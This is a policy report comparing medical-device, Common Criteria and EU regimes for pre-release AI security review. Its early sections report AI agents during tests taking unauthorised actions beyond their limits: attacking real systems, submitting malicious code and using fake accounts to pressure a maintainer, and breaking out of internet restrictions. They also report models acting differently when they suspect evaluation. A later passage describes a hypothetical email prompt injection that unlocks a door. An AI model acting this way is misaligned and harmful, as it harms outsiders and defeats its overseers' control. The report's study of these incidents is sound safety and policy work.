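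Tests of closed models can also give some warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest gains in closed models as quickly. If they do, an ability that a reviewer accepts in a closed model today because the developer's filters contain it could be available within a year in an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without those filters.

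### Models that attacked real systems during tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. Seven models tried, over 122 runs, to solve challenges such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full ability. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

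In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented harm. The behaviour started on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI shut everything down within about an hour.

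AISI's mistakes partly explain what happened. Some runs had a faulty prompt that made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated replay of the incident, carried out for AISI. The researchers edited the notes the model carried forward from its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

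The replays showed that a reviewer who relies on a written interview can judge a model to be safer than it is. When the researchers simply asked Mythos 5 about the situation, it often said that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models they tested frequently carried out attacks that they called harmful when asked, although the size of the gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

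Newer models pose the opposite problem, because they may behave well only when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but it reasoned more often that someone might be evaluating it, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. In separate simulations, AISI found that Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

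Other tests had already gone wrong in 2026, and some of the damage went unnoticed for months. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused in January and Anthropic discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the same evaluation partner had built the test, and the models were wrongly told that they had no internet connection.

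During internal testing at OpenAI, models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly obtain data from the affected infrastructure. They had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the investigators saw only part of what had happened.

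### Whether review at public release comes too late

None of these incidents required a public release, so a government review at launch would have come after the damage. Charnock, Williams and colleagues make this argument about internal use in general. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external connection shortly before launch, so they learn little about how the developer monitors its own agents or what those agents are allowed to access.

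One proposal is for evaluators to work inside the company continuously, with the same kind of access as its own staff. The first trial suggests that this can find problems a launch review would not. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. But the trial involved only one person and part of one system, so it provides little evidence about whether the method would work across a whole company.

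One objection to earlier review is that it could lead to more incidents during testing, at least while evaluators are still learning how to contain the models they test. AISI was the reviewer in July, and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during security evaluations. Testing a model earlier and more often means running it more often with its filters off, on tasks that reward breaking into systems.

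In response, AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. These measures make the tests safer but may make them less realistic. A model that can't download the tools available to a real attacker may look weaker than it is, and it may detect from the restrictions that it is being tested.

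Public release is still a sensible deadline for some checks, because it greatly increases the number of people who can try to misuse a model, and open weights cannot be recalled once released. Tests of resistance to prompt injection also fit this deadline, because they depend on the finished product, which may not exist earlier. Checks on internal agents and on the security of the test environment have to come before the first test that could reach an outside system. That requirement would apply to government evaluators as well as developers, since AISI had an unfiltered Mythos 5 connected to the internet for three days before it noticed what the model was doing.

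## Security review of medical devices and certified chips

Some supporters of reviewing AI models before release point to older regimes for other products. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process that would hold new models back until they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Its device rules are a closer comparison than its drug rules, because many devices run software and connect to networks, and since 2023 their makers have had to document how they keep them secure. Common Criteria, an international scheme, has certified chips, operating systems and other security products since about 2000. Researchers can use its public records to check how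 often certified products turned out to have flaws.

### What the maker of a medical device must submit

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, and its guidance for makers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), counts a device with a USB port even if the maker never meant it to go online.

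The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* lists what an application to sell such a device must include. The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must have design and maintenance processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. It must also release patches on a regular schedule for ordinary known flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones.

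The maker must also list the device's software components, including any that it bought or took from open-source projects. This list helps when a flaw turns up in a component that many makers use. In December 2021 attackers were widely exploiting a flaw in Log4j, software that keeps activity logs, and the FDA warned that some medical devices contained it. A hospital with component lists can search them for Log4j instead of having to ask every maker.

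The FDA recommends that device makers submit an analysis of likely threats, a description of the device's security architecture, and test results, as evidence of secure design. This guidance isn't binding, so a maker can meet the law in another way. The FDA mostly reviews documents, while the maker runs the tests or pays someone else to run them.

### Refusals and waiting times

The FDA can refuse to accept an application before reviewing its substance. In a notice also titled *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023), it gave makers until 1 October 2023 to prepare, and said it would generally help them supply missing security documents until then. After that, it could refuse applications that lacked them.

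A complete application can still fail. Under 510(k), the most common route to market, the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA's guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. The FDA might ask for more test data, and if the data were inadequate, it would probably reject the software because nurses rely on accurate alarms.

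Outright rejections are rare. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) shows that the agency's surgical devices office rejected 11 of the 544 devices from the 2025 fiscal year that it had decided on, and makers withdrew another 40 applications. The figures don't show how many of these cases involved security.

The same update gives waiting times for 510(k) applications, including the days makers spent answering questions. Fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023, was the first in which the FDA could refuse an application for missing security documents.

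| FDA office | Average days to decision, 2023 / 2024 / 2025 | Turned away at first screening, 2023 / 2024 / 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical and infection control | 132 / 128 / 130 | 20.0% / 5.8% / 6.8% |
| Neurological and physical medicine | 156 / 156 / 142 | 30.9% / 8.9% / 9.5% |
| Orthopedic | 109 / 111 / 109 | 15.2% / 4.3% / 5.0% |

Waiting times barely changed in two of the offices and fell in the third, so these figures give no sign that the security rule caused long delays. But many of the devices, such as bone screws, contain no software, and including them could hide a slowdown for devices with software. A few applications from 2025 were also still undecided. The fall in the share of applications turned away is harder to interpret because the FDA's figures combine two methods of screening.

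Across all its offices, the FDA met its target of an average of 128 days for applications from 2023 but missed a stricter target of 124 days for 2024, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. Waits may have grown since then. The investment firm BTIG estimates that 510(k) clearance took an average of about 156 days in the first half of 2026, up seven or eight days, according to MedTech Dive (2026). BTIG's figure isn't directly comparable with the FDA's because the FDA groups applications by the year they arrived.

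There is little evidence yet on whether the law has made devices safer. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists eleven security alerts from 2019 to 2022 and only one between the law's start and mid-2025, a January 2025 warning about patient monitors from Contec and Epsimed. This drop isn't good evidence that the law worked, because the law doesn't cover applications submitted before it took effect, and hospitals still use many devices that never went through the new review. Injuries can't be used to measure improvement either, because the FDA says it knows of no injuries or deaths from the flaws on its list, including those it found before the law.

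### Approving an AI device's updates in advance

Approval before sale is awkward for a medical device that uses AI, because its maker will probably want to retrain it later. The 2022 law that created section 524B also allowed the FDA to approve such changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the original application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how each could affect the device's benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again.

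Suppose a program marks possible strokes on brain scans. The plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, provided each new version finds at least as many strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. The maker would have to apply again to make the program look for tumours as well, because that would change what the device is for.

When a change does require a new application, the amount of security paperwork depends on the kind of change. The FDA asks for full documents for a new type of connection or a different login method. It accepts a shorter file for changes that are unlikely to affect security, such as a change to an algorithm that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. This is reasonable for most medical software, but it would be a poor rule for a language model, because retraining can leave the structure and connections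 unchanged and still make the model more likely to obey an instruction hidden in an email.

### How a laboratory certifies a product

Under Common Criteria, a product's maker decides what the examiners will check. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification (2019)* describes the steps. The maker writes a document called a Security Target, which defines the product and the security requirements it is supposed to meet, and gathers evidence that the product meets them. A private laboratory then checks the evidence against the target, tests the product and looks for vulnerabilities. If the product passes, a national authority issues a certificate. Makers can usually sell a product without one, but some buyers, especially governments, require it.

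Certificates come in levels, and a higher level means closer scrutiny and a higher price. A study of the scheme's public records, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), puts the cost of certification at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and the time at months or even years. A certificate covers one fixed configuration of the product. A maker can get minor changes accepted without repeating the whole evaluation, but until a security patch is accepted, a customer who installs it may no longer be running the certified version.

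The assumptions in the target can matter more than the level. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera that was evaluated on the assumption that no attacker could connect to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested its network connection. They also cite an earlier analysis of a version of Windows whose fairly high-level certificate applied only if the users were well managed and not hostile. An ordinary buyer could learn little from either certificate about the attacks to expect, even if both were accurate.

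### Certified chips that made weak keys

In 2017 researchers found that chips from the German company Infineon, used in many identity cards and computers, had been producing weak cryptographic keys. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected keys for RSA, a common method for signing and encrypting documents. In RSA, a chip picks two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product. Anyone who can work out *p* and *q* from the product can sign documents as the card's owner.

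Finding large primes is slow work for the small processor on a card, as the technology company Cybernetica explains in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*. Infineon's software took a shortcut and built each prime from a formula:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed product of many small primes, and only *k* and *a* vary. The formula produces only a tiny fraction of the primes of the right size, and this pattern gave attackers enough information to recover *p* from the public key. The Internet Society's *ROCA* (2017) points out that the pattern also shows in the public key, so attackers could pick out the weak keys.

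Estonia was badly exposed because nearly 5,000 public and private services relied on its identity cards. Early reports put the number of affected cards at 750,000, but the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) later gave 800,000. The authority estimates that at least a billion chips worldwide had the flaw. IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* reports that Spanish police deactivated the digital certificates on affected identity cards, and that a local news site estimated the flaw could affect more than 17 million cards.

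IT Pro quotes Estonia's former president, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, as saying Infineon had known of the flaw since February 2017 and that neither it nor the card's manufacturer told the government. A notice sent to EU members in June named two affected products and a company that had built on Infineon's chips, but not Infineon. Estonian officials learned of the problem only when the researchers wrote to them on 30 August. Estonia kept issuing vulnerable cards until 25 October and suspended the affected ones in early November, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017).

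Even a careful reader of the certification records could have missed the connection between the June notice and Estonia's cards. Janovsky and colleagues traced the products in the notice back to their chips and found more than a hundred certificates that referred to those chips. Estonia's was not among them, because its cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library. An expert could have found the connection by searching for the library, but the notice mentioned only a "weakness in asymmetric crypto library". A full list of software components, like the one section 524B requires, would have made the search much easier.

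Estonia could repair its cards because it had prepared for something like this. Cardholders could update their cards from any computer with a card reader, and the chips already contained other cryptographic software to switch to. The authority says the damage would have been much worse without that alternative software.

### What certification records show about flaws

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how often certified products have flaws, which a single case like ROCA can't show. They matched 5,356 current and expired certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 products, or about 7%.

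That figure is probably far too low. The researchers could match only 684 of the certificates to products in the database, and the 362 vulnerable products make up just over half of those. But half may be too high for certified products in general, since products with known flaws are more likely to appear in the database. The database also has very little on smart cards, the kind of product that ROCA affected.

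About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification. The other 41% were already public, and the records usually don't show whether the maker had patched them or the laboratory had missed them. The flaws resembled those in open-source software and were mostly ordinary, such as failures to check input.

Products certified at higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but not fewer of them. The correlation between certification level and severity was −0.28, where −1 would mean that severity always fell as the level rose. Some individual requirements, including better test coverage and vulnerability assessment, had slightly stronger correlations, up to −0.35. Janovsky and colleagues call these relationships strong, which seems overstated. Products with high-level certificates may also differ in other ways, such as being simpler or having more careful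 makers. The study has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show how many flaws certification catches.

The scheme was also slow to deal with flaws after certification. In one case, three vulnerabilities were public before the product was certified, but the maker fixed them through an official update three years after certification. In another, the maker left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that users would keep it off. Several makers argued that a flaw lay outside the certified part of the product, and gave their reasons in reports the public can't read.

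Janovsky and colleagues also object that makers pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, which gives a laboratory a reason to pass products that should fail. Since the laboratories' methods and results are mostly confidential, other experts can't repeat the tests. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether anyone examined how the chips affected by ROCA generated their primes.

### Why drug approval is a poor model for AI

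Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues for binding review but questions Hassett's comparison of AI models to drugs. It notes that a drug is a compound with a known formula, while a model behaves differently after retraining, with different users, or when connected to other systems. The executive order that followed in June barred its own use to create a licensing requirement.

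Drugs and devices also have a stated use that a reviewer can weigh risks against. Weak encryption on a nursing alarm matters because a false alarm or a missing one could harm a patient. A general-purpose model might write a poem in one conversation and look for flaws in a bank's software in the next, so a reviewer has no single use to weigh risks against. Its developer could write something like a Security Target but leave out the hardest cases, as the camera's maker did. If the developer assumed in that document that all incoming text was trustworthy, the model could pass without being tested against prompt injection.

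The 510(k) route requires a new product to closely resemble an old one, but new frontier models attract customers because they can do things that earlier ones couldn't. GPT-6 Astra broke into the UK's hardest test network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so a reviewer could hardly call the two equivalent in hacking ability. The most important releases would therefore need something closer to premarket approval, the FDA's stricter route. Premarket approval took an average of 599 days in the first half of 2026, according to MedTech Dive, although that average covered only 23 devices and a few outliers raised it.

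Even the 156 days of an average 510(k) review would be a long time in AI. That is slightly longer than the doubling time that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for hacking tasks. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so by the time a five-month review ended, anyone might already be able to download a model with similar abilities. The review could still improve the closed model's safeguards, but it would do less to keep those abilities away from attackers.

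Security testing also differs from a drug trial because attackers adapt to a model's defences, while a drug's side effects don't adapt to the trial. A security test therefore can't prove that a model is safe. Section 524B doesn't require such proof for devices either, since makers only have to provide reasonable assurance.

Just Security replies that hacking ability, at least, can be tested objectively, because a model either exploits a real vulnerability or it doesn't. A success is strong evidence that a model has the ability, but, as with other security tests, a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A legal threshold for hacking ability could work, but it would miss some models whose ability exceeds it.

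### What could still apply to AI

The comparison with devices works much better for a product built on a model than for the model itself. The hospital assistant imagined earlier has a stated use and a limited set of users, and its maker can list the databases and tools it connects to. A change control plan could suit it well. Under such a plan, the maker might be free to switch to a newer version of the model if the assistant still passed a fixed set of prompt injection tests, but would have to apply again before letting it send email. The tests would need regular updating because attackers would find methods that the original ones did not cover.

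A component list that includes the exact version of the model would also be useful. Thousands of products can depend on one model, much as Estonia's cards and many other products depended on one Infineon library. If researchers found a new way to manipulate that model, a hospital could check the list to see whether its assistant used the model. A developer may change a model behind an online service without the assistant's maker knowing, so developers would have to announce such changes to keep the list accurate.

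A regulator could also refuse incomplete applications for AI products, as the FDA does for devices. The applicant would have to state which model the product uses, who handles reports of flaws and how quickly patches will follow. An official could check that those answers are included without settling any dispute about what the model might do. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies similar duties to a much wider range of products. This check would probably be cheaper than the $3 million review in the earlier example, but it would catch fewer flaws.

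The repair plan would be hardest to carry over to open-weight models. Estonia could update cards already in use, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone install a better version. Before release, a reviewer would have to consider what happens if nobody ever installs one.

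## The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require makers of almost any product sold in the EU that can connect to a network to list its software components, fix its flaws and accept reports of new ones. These duties are much like those section 524B places on makers of medical devices. The AI Act, also from 2024, adds security duties for some AI systems and for the most powerful models. Under both laws, a company can usually release a product without waiting for an authority to approve it.

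### How EU product law works

The Cyber Resilience Act and much of the AI Act follow a method the EU has long used to regulate goods such as toys and machinery. The law sets out essential requirements, such as protecting stored data from unauthorised access, in general terms. European standards organisations then write harmonised standards with the technical detail. A maker can meet a requirement in another way, but authorities presume that a product that follows the standard complies.

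Before sale, the maker carries out a conformity assessment, which means checking the product against the requirements and recording the evidence. The maker can usually do this alone. For some riskier products, an outside assessor authorised by a member state, called a notified body, must take part. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. National authorities can demand the evidence later. Most products reach buyers without an outside assessment, but the declaration makes the maker legally responsible if it is wrong.

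### Apps, websites and the servers behind them

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software whose foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network. It excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own rules. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, the Act covers software that users install on their own devices, such as a phone app, but not software that runs remotely and that they only access.

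A server still counts as part of a product if the product's maker designed it or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Oddly, this seems to mean that the act treats the same chatbot differently depending on how people reach it. If one company makes both a chatbot's phone app and the servers that answer users' questions, those servers probably count as part of the app. Someone who opens the same chatbot in a browser is using a service outside the act. The act would not cover a company that offered only a website, or the hospital assistant imagined earlier if staff reached it through a browser. Another EU law, Directive 2022/2555, covers medium-sized and large cloud companies, but it regulates how a company manages its own security and doesn't require an assessment of each product before release.

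### The essential requirements

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must protect the data it handles, collect no more than it needs, and give attackers as few ways in as possible. After the sale, the maker must test the product regularly, fix flaws without delay and normally provide free security updates. This support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

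The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to language models. Read strictly, it could keep every assistant that reads email off the market, since attackers in Gray Swan's contest eventually broke every model they tried. But the act ties the requirement to the maker's risk assessment. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that some risk may remain if the maker has dealt with it well enough to meet the requirements. Otherwise the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. For an assistant like Copilot, that could mean giving up one of the three abilities in Willison's test. The acceptable level of prompt injection risk will probably depend on the standards and on the first disputes with authorities.

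An update triggers a new assessment if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks, although the maker need not repeat tests on parts the update doesn't affect. Orrick also reports that makers must check whether new threats call for new tests, so repeating the same tests at intervals is not enough. This approach suits AI assistants better than a Common Criteria certificate, which covers one fixed version.

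### Which products need an outside assessor

The act sorts products by their main function.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most products | The maker |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, smart home assistants, some connected toys | The maker, if it fully applies suitable standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant chips | A notified body, or an EU certification scheme |
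| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An EU certification scheme if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

The assessment route for class I products depends on whether suitable standards exist. If the standards are not ready by December 2027, every maker of a browser or home assistant will need an outside assessor at about the same time. Under the act, member states must try to have enough of these assessors, called notified bodies, by 11 December 2026 to avoid such a bottleneck.

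The list of classes only partly matches the argument for mandatory review, which was strongest for assistants that handle other people's medical records or loan applications. A general-purpose assistant for the home is in class I, but the list has no entry for an assistant that handles records at work. If the act covered such a product and it was not a medical device, it would probably be in the default class, and its maker would assess it without an outside reviewer. The Commission can add categories to the list.

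### Reporting and fines

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Makers must report severe security incidents on a similar timetable. They must also tell affected users. These duties cover even products put on sale before the rest of the act applies.

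The reporting duty doesn't cover flaws that researchers find in good faith. Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak, since the company said nobody had exploited the flaw. Authorities will therefore hear about attacks but may not learn of flaws that nobody has exploited, unless makers report them voluntarily.

A maker that breaks the essential requirements or the reporting rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving misleading information to an authority or a notified body can cost up to €5 million or 1%.

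### Costs, small firms and open-source developers

When the Commission proposed the act in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost makers up to about €29 billion in total, and that fewer security incidents would save companies roughly €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The saving depends on how many attacks the rules prevent, which nobody could measure before the rules took effect. It is also an average, so a small firm whose product would never have been attacked might not share in it.

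Small firms object that paperwork and assessment take a larger share of their budgets than of large firms' budgets. The Cyber Resilience Act lets small firms file simplified documentation, calls for lower assessment fees, and exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. They must still meet the essential requirements. The default class may help them more than any of these concessions, because firms whose products fall into it don't have to pay an outside assessor.

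Open-source developers, often unpaid, publish code that anyone may use and change. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations warned in an open letter that the proposed Cyber Resilience Act could discourage people from publishing software. A volunteer might have become responsible for code that a large company later built into a product.

The final act mostly resolves this objection. It doesn't apply to free software that its developers don't make money from, or to people who contribute code to a project they don't control. A company that builds open-source code into its product must check that the code doesn't weaken the product's security and report any flaws it finds to the code's maintainers. Foundations and companies that support such projects over the long term, which the act calls open-source software stewards, need a security policy and have some reporting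 duties, but authorities can't fine them.

It is still somewhat unclear when a project becomes commercial. The act's preamble says that charging for technical support can make a project commercial if the price more than covers the costs. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance is more lenient, and merely offering paid support separately does not bring free software under the act. But the guidance is not binding, so a court could disagree.

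The same exemption may cover a developer that gives away a model's weights and earns nothing from them, if weights count as software. Under the act, the companies that sell products built on that model would then be responsible for the security of those products.

### High-risk AI systems and the postponed dates

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, or because it is a safety component in certain regulated products. The security requirement covers attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

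These duties have not started. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, one of its reasons was that the standards, which are meant to supply the technical detail, were not ready.

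National enforcement is late too. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the security requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies to high-risk AI systems covered by both laws, to the extent that the system's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirement. The maker must still show separately that the system is accurate and robust. The AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies to both sets of rules. But if that procedure would let the maker assess its own system and the Cyber Resilience Act would require an outside assessor, an outside assessor must examine the system's security.

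This shortcut works in only one direction and only for high-risk systems. A developer can't use its work under the AI Act's rules for frontier models to show that a product is secure under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Frontier models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough that their faults or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Article 55 covers dangerous abilities and the theft of model weights, but it doesn't require developers to check whether each product built on a model keeps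 its users' data safe.

Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3, although a company that expects attacks by states should plan for those as well. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time of release, but the Code does not require the office to approve the release.

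Signatories must also give the AI Office a safety framework, the kind of policy that METR compared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

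That is a demanding benchmark for a young industry, and it measures what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found matters more for enforcement than the scores do. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, and an official would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

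### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). After the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall of an open-weight model could only stop further official downloads.

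The publicly reported uses of these powers so far are requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent the first on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Its questions cover security, outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

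Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which could arguably include a test that accidentally reached real companies' computers. If the exemption applies, the AI Office may have to wait for a release before it can act on the kind of failure that has already happened during testing.

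The AI Office also has limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit of that size would struggle to test every new version of every frontier model in depth. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations, like METR's trial at Anthropic.

### One home device under both laws

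Suppose a small European company sells a home hub in 2028. The hub answers questions, reads the family's email to set reminders, and controls the heating and the front door. It sends each request to the company's server, which adds details about the household and passes everything to a frontier model that a US developer runs online.

| Part | Main security rules | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Hub and phone app | Cyber Resilience Act, class I | The maker, or a notified body if the maker has not fully applied suitable standards |
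| The maker's server | Cyber Resilience Act, as part of the hub | The same |
| The frontier model | AI Act, Article 55 | Its developer; the AI Office if it chooses to |
| The model's behaviour inside the hub | The maker's own risk assessment | The maker; a notified body only if one is already involved |

The frontier model doesn't count as part of the hub, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes cloud services designed by others outside the hub maker's responsibility. The model's developer may have tested it thoroughly against attacks before release, but not while it was connected to this family's inbox and front door. Article 15 of the AI Act probably wouldn't apply either, since an ordinary home assistant is unlikely to be a high-risk system. The Act would mainly require the hub to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

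Suppose a stranger sends the family an email with a hidden instruction to unlock the door at 2 a.m. The maker should have considered this attack in its risk assessment and could have required a person to confirm each unlocking. A notified body might have noticed the danger if it had examined the hub. But if the maker fully followed suitable standards, nobody outside the company had to examine the hub before it went on sale.

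The problem gets worse when the developer retrains the model. A hub maker with a notified body's certificate must report changes that may affect the hub's security and get them approved, but it may not know that the model has changed. The AI Office could examine the new model but would have no particular reason to test it in this hub. Neither law clearly requires anyone to repeat the email attack before the new version starts controlling the door.

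The maker could also avoid class I by selling a thermostat with the same assistant built in. That product is still mainly a thermostat, and building in an assistant doesn't by itself move a product into a stricter class. The maker could then assess the thermostat without an outside assessor, even if it followed no standards.

A version that monitored a patient's heart could count as a medical device. The EU's medical device rules would then apply instead of the Cyber Resilience Act. If the AI part were high-risk, Article 15 of the AI Act would apply from August 2028. An outside assessor would be more likely to examine the device, but the online model could still change afterward.

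In every version, the family's emails pass through the maker's server to the model's developer. What those companies may do with them depends mostly on data protection law.

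## European data protection authorities and the launch of chatbots

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main law on personal data since 2018. It covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever those companies are based. Each member state has an authority that enforces it, and some authorities have already delayed chatbots or shut them down. They are the closest thing Europe has to a review board for products that handle personal data, although they weren't set up to review AI models.

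### The assessment and the consultation

Article 35 of the European Union's GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the hospital assistant imagined earlier, that would normally be the hospital, even though the model's developer knows far more about the model.

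Large-scale use of health data, large-scale monitoring of public places, and important decisions about people based on automated profiling always require an assessment. National authorities publish lists of other cases that require one.

The assessment must describe the planned use of the data and its purpose, and explain why that use is necessary and proportionate. It must also evaluate the risks to people and set out safeguards, including security measures. If the risks change, the controller may have to review whether it is still following the assessment. The controller usually keeps the document private, but an authority can demand a copy.

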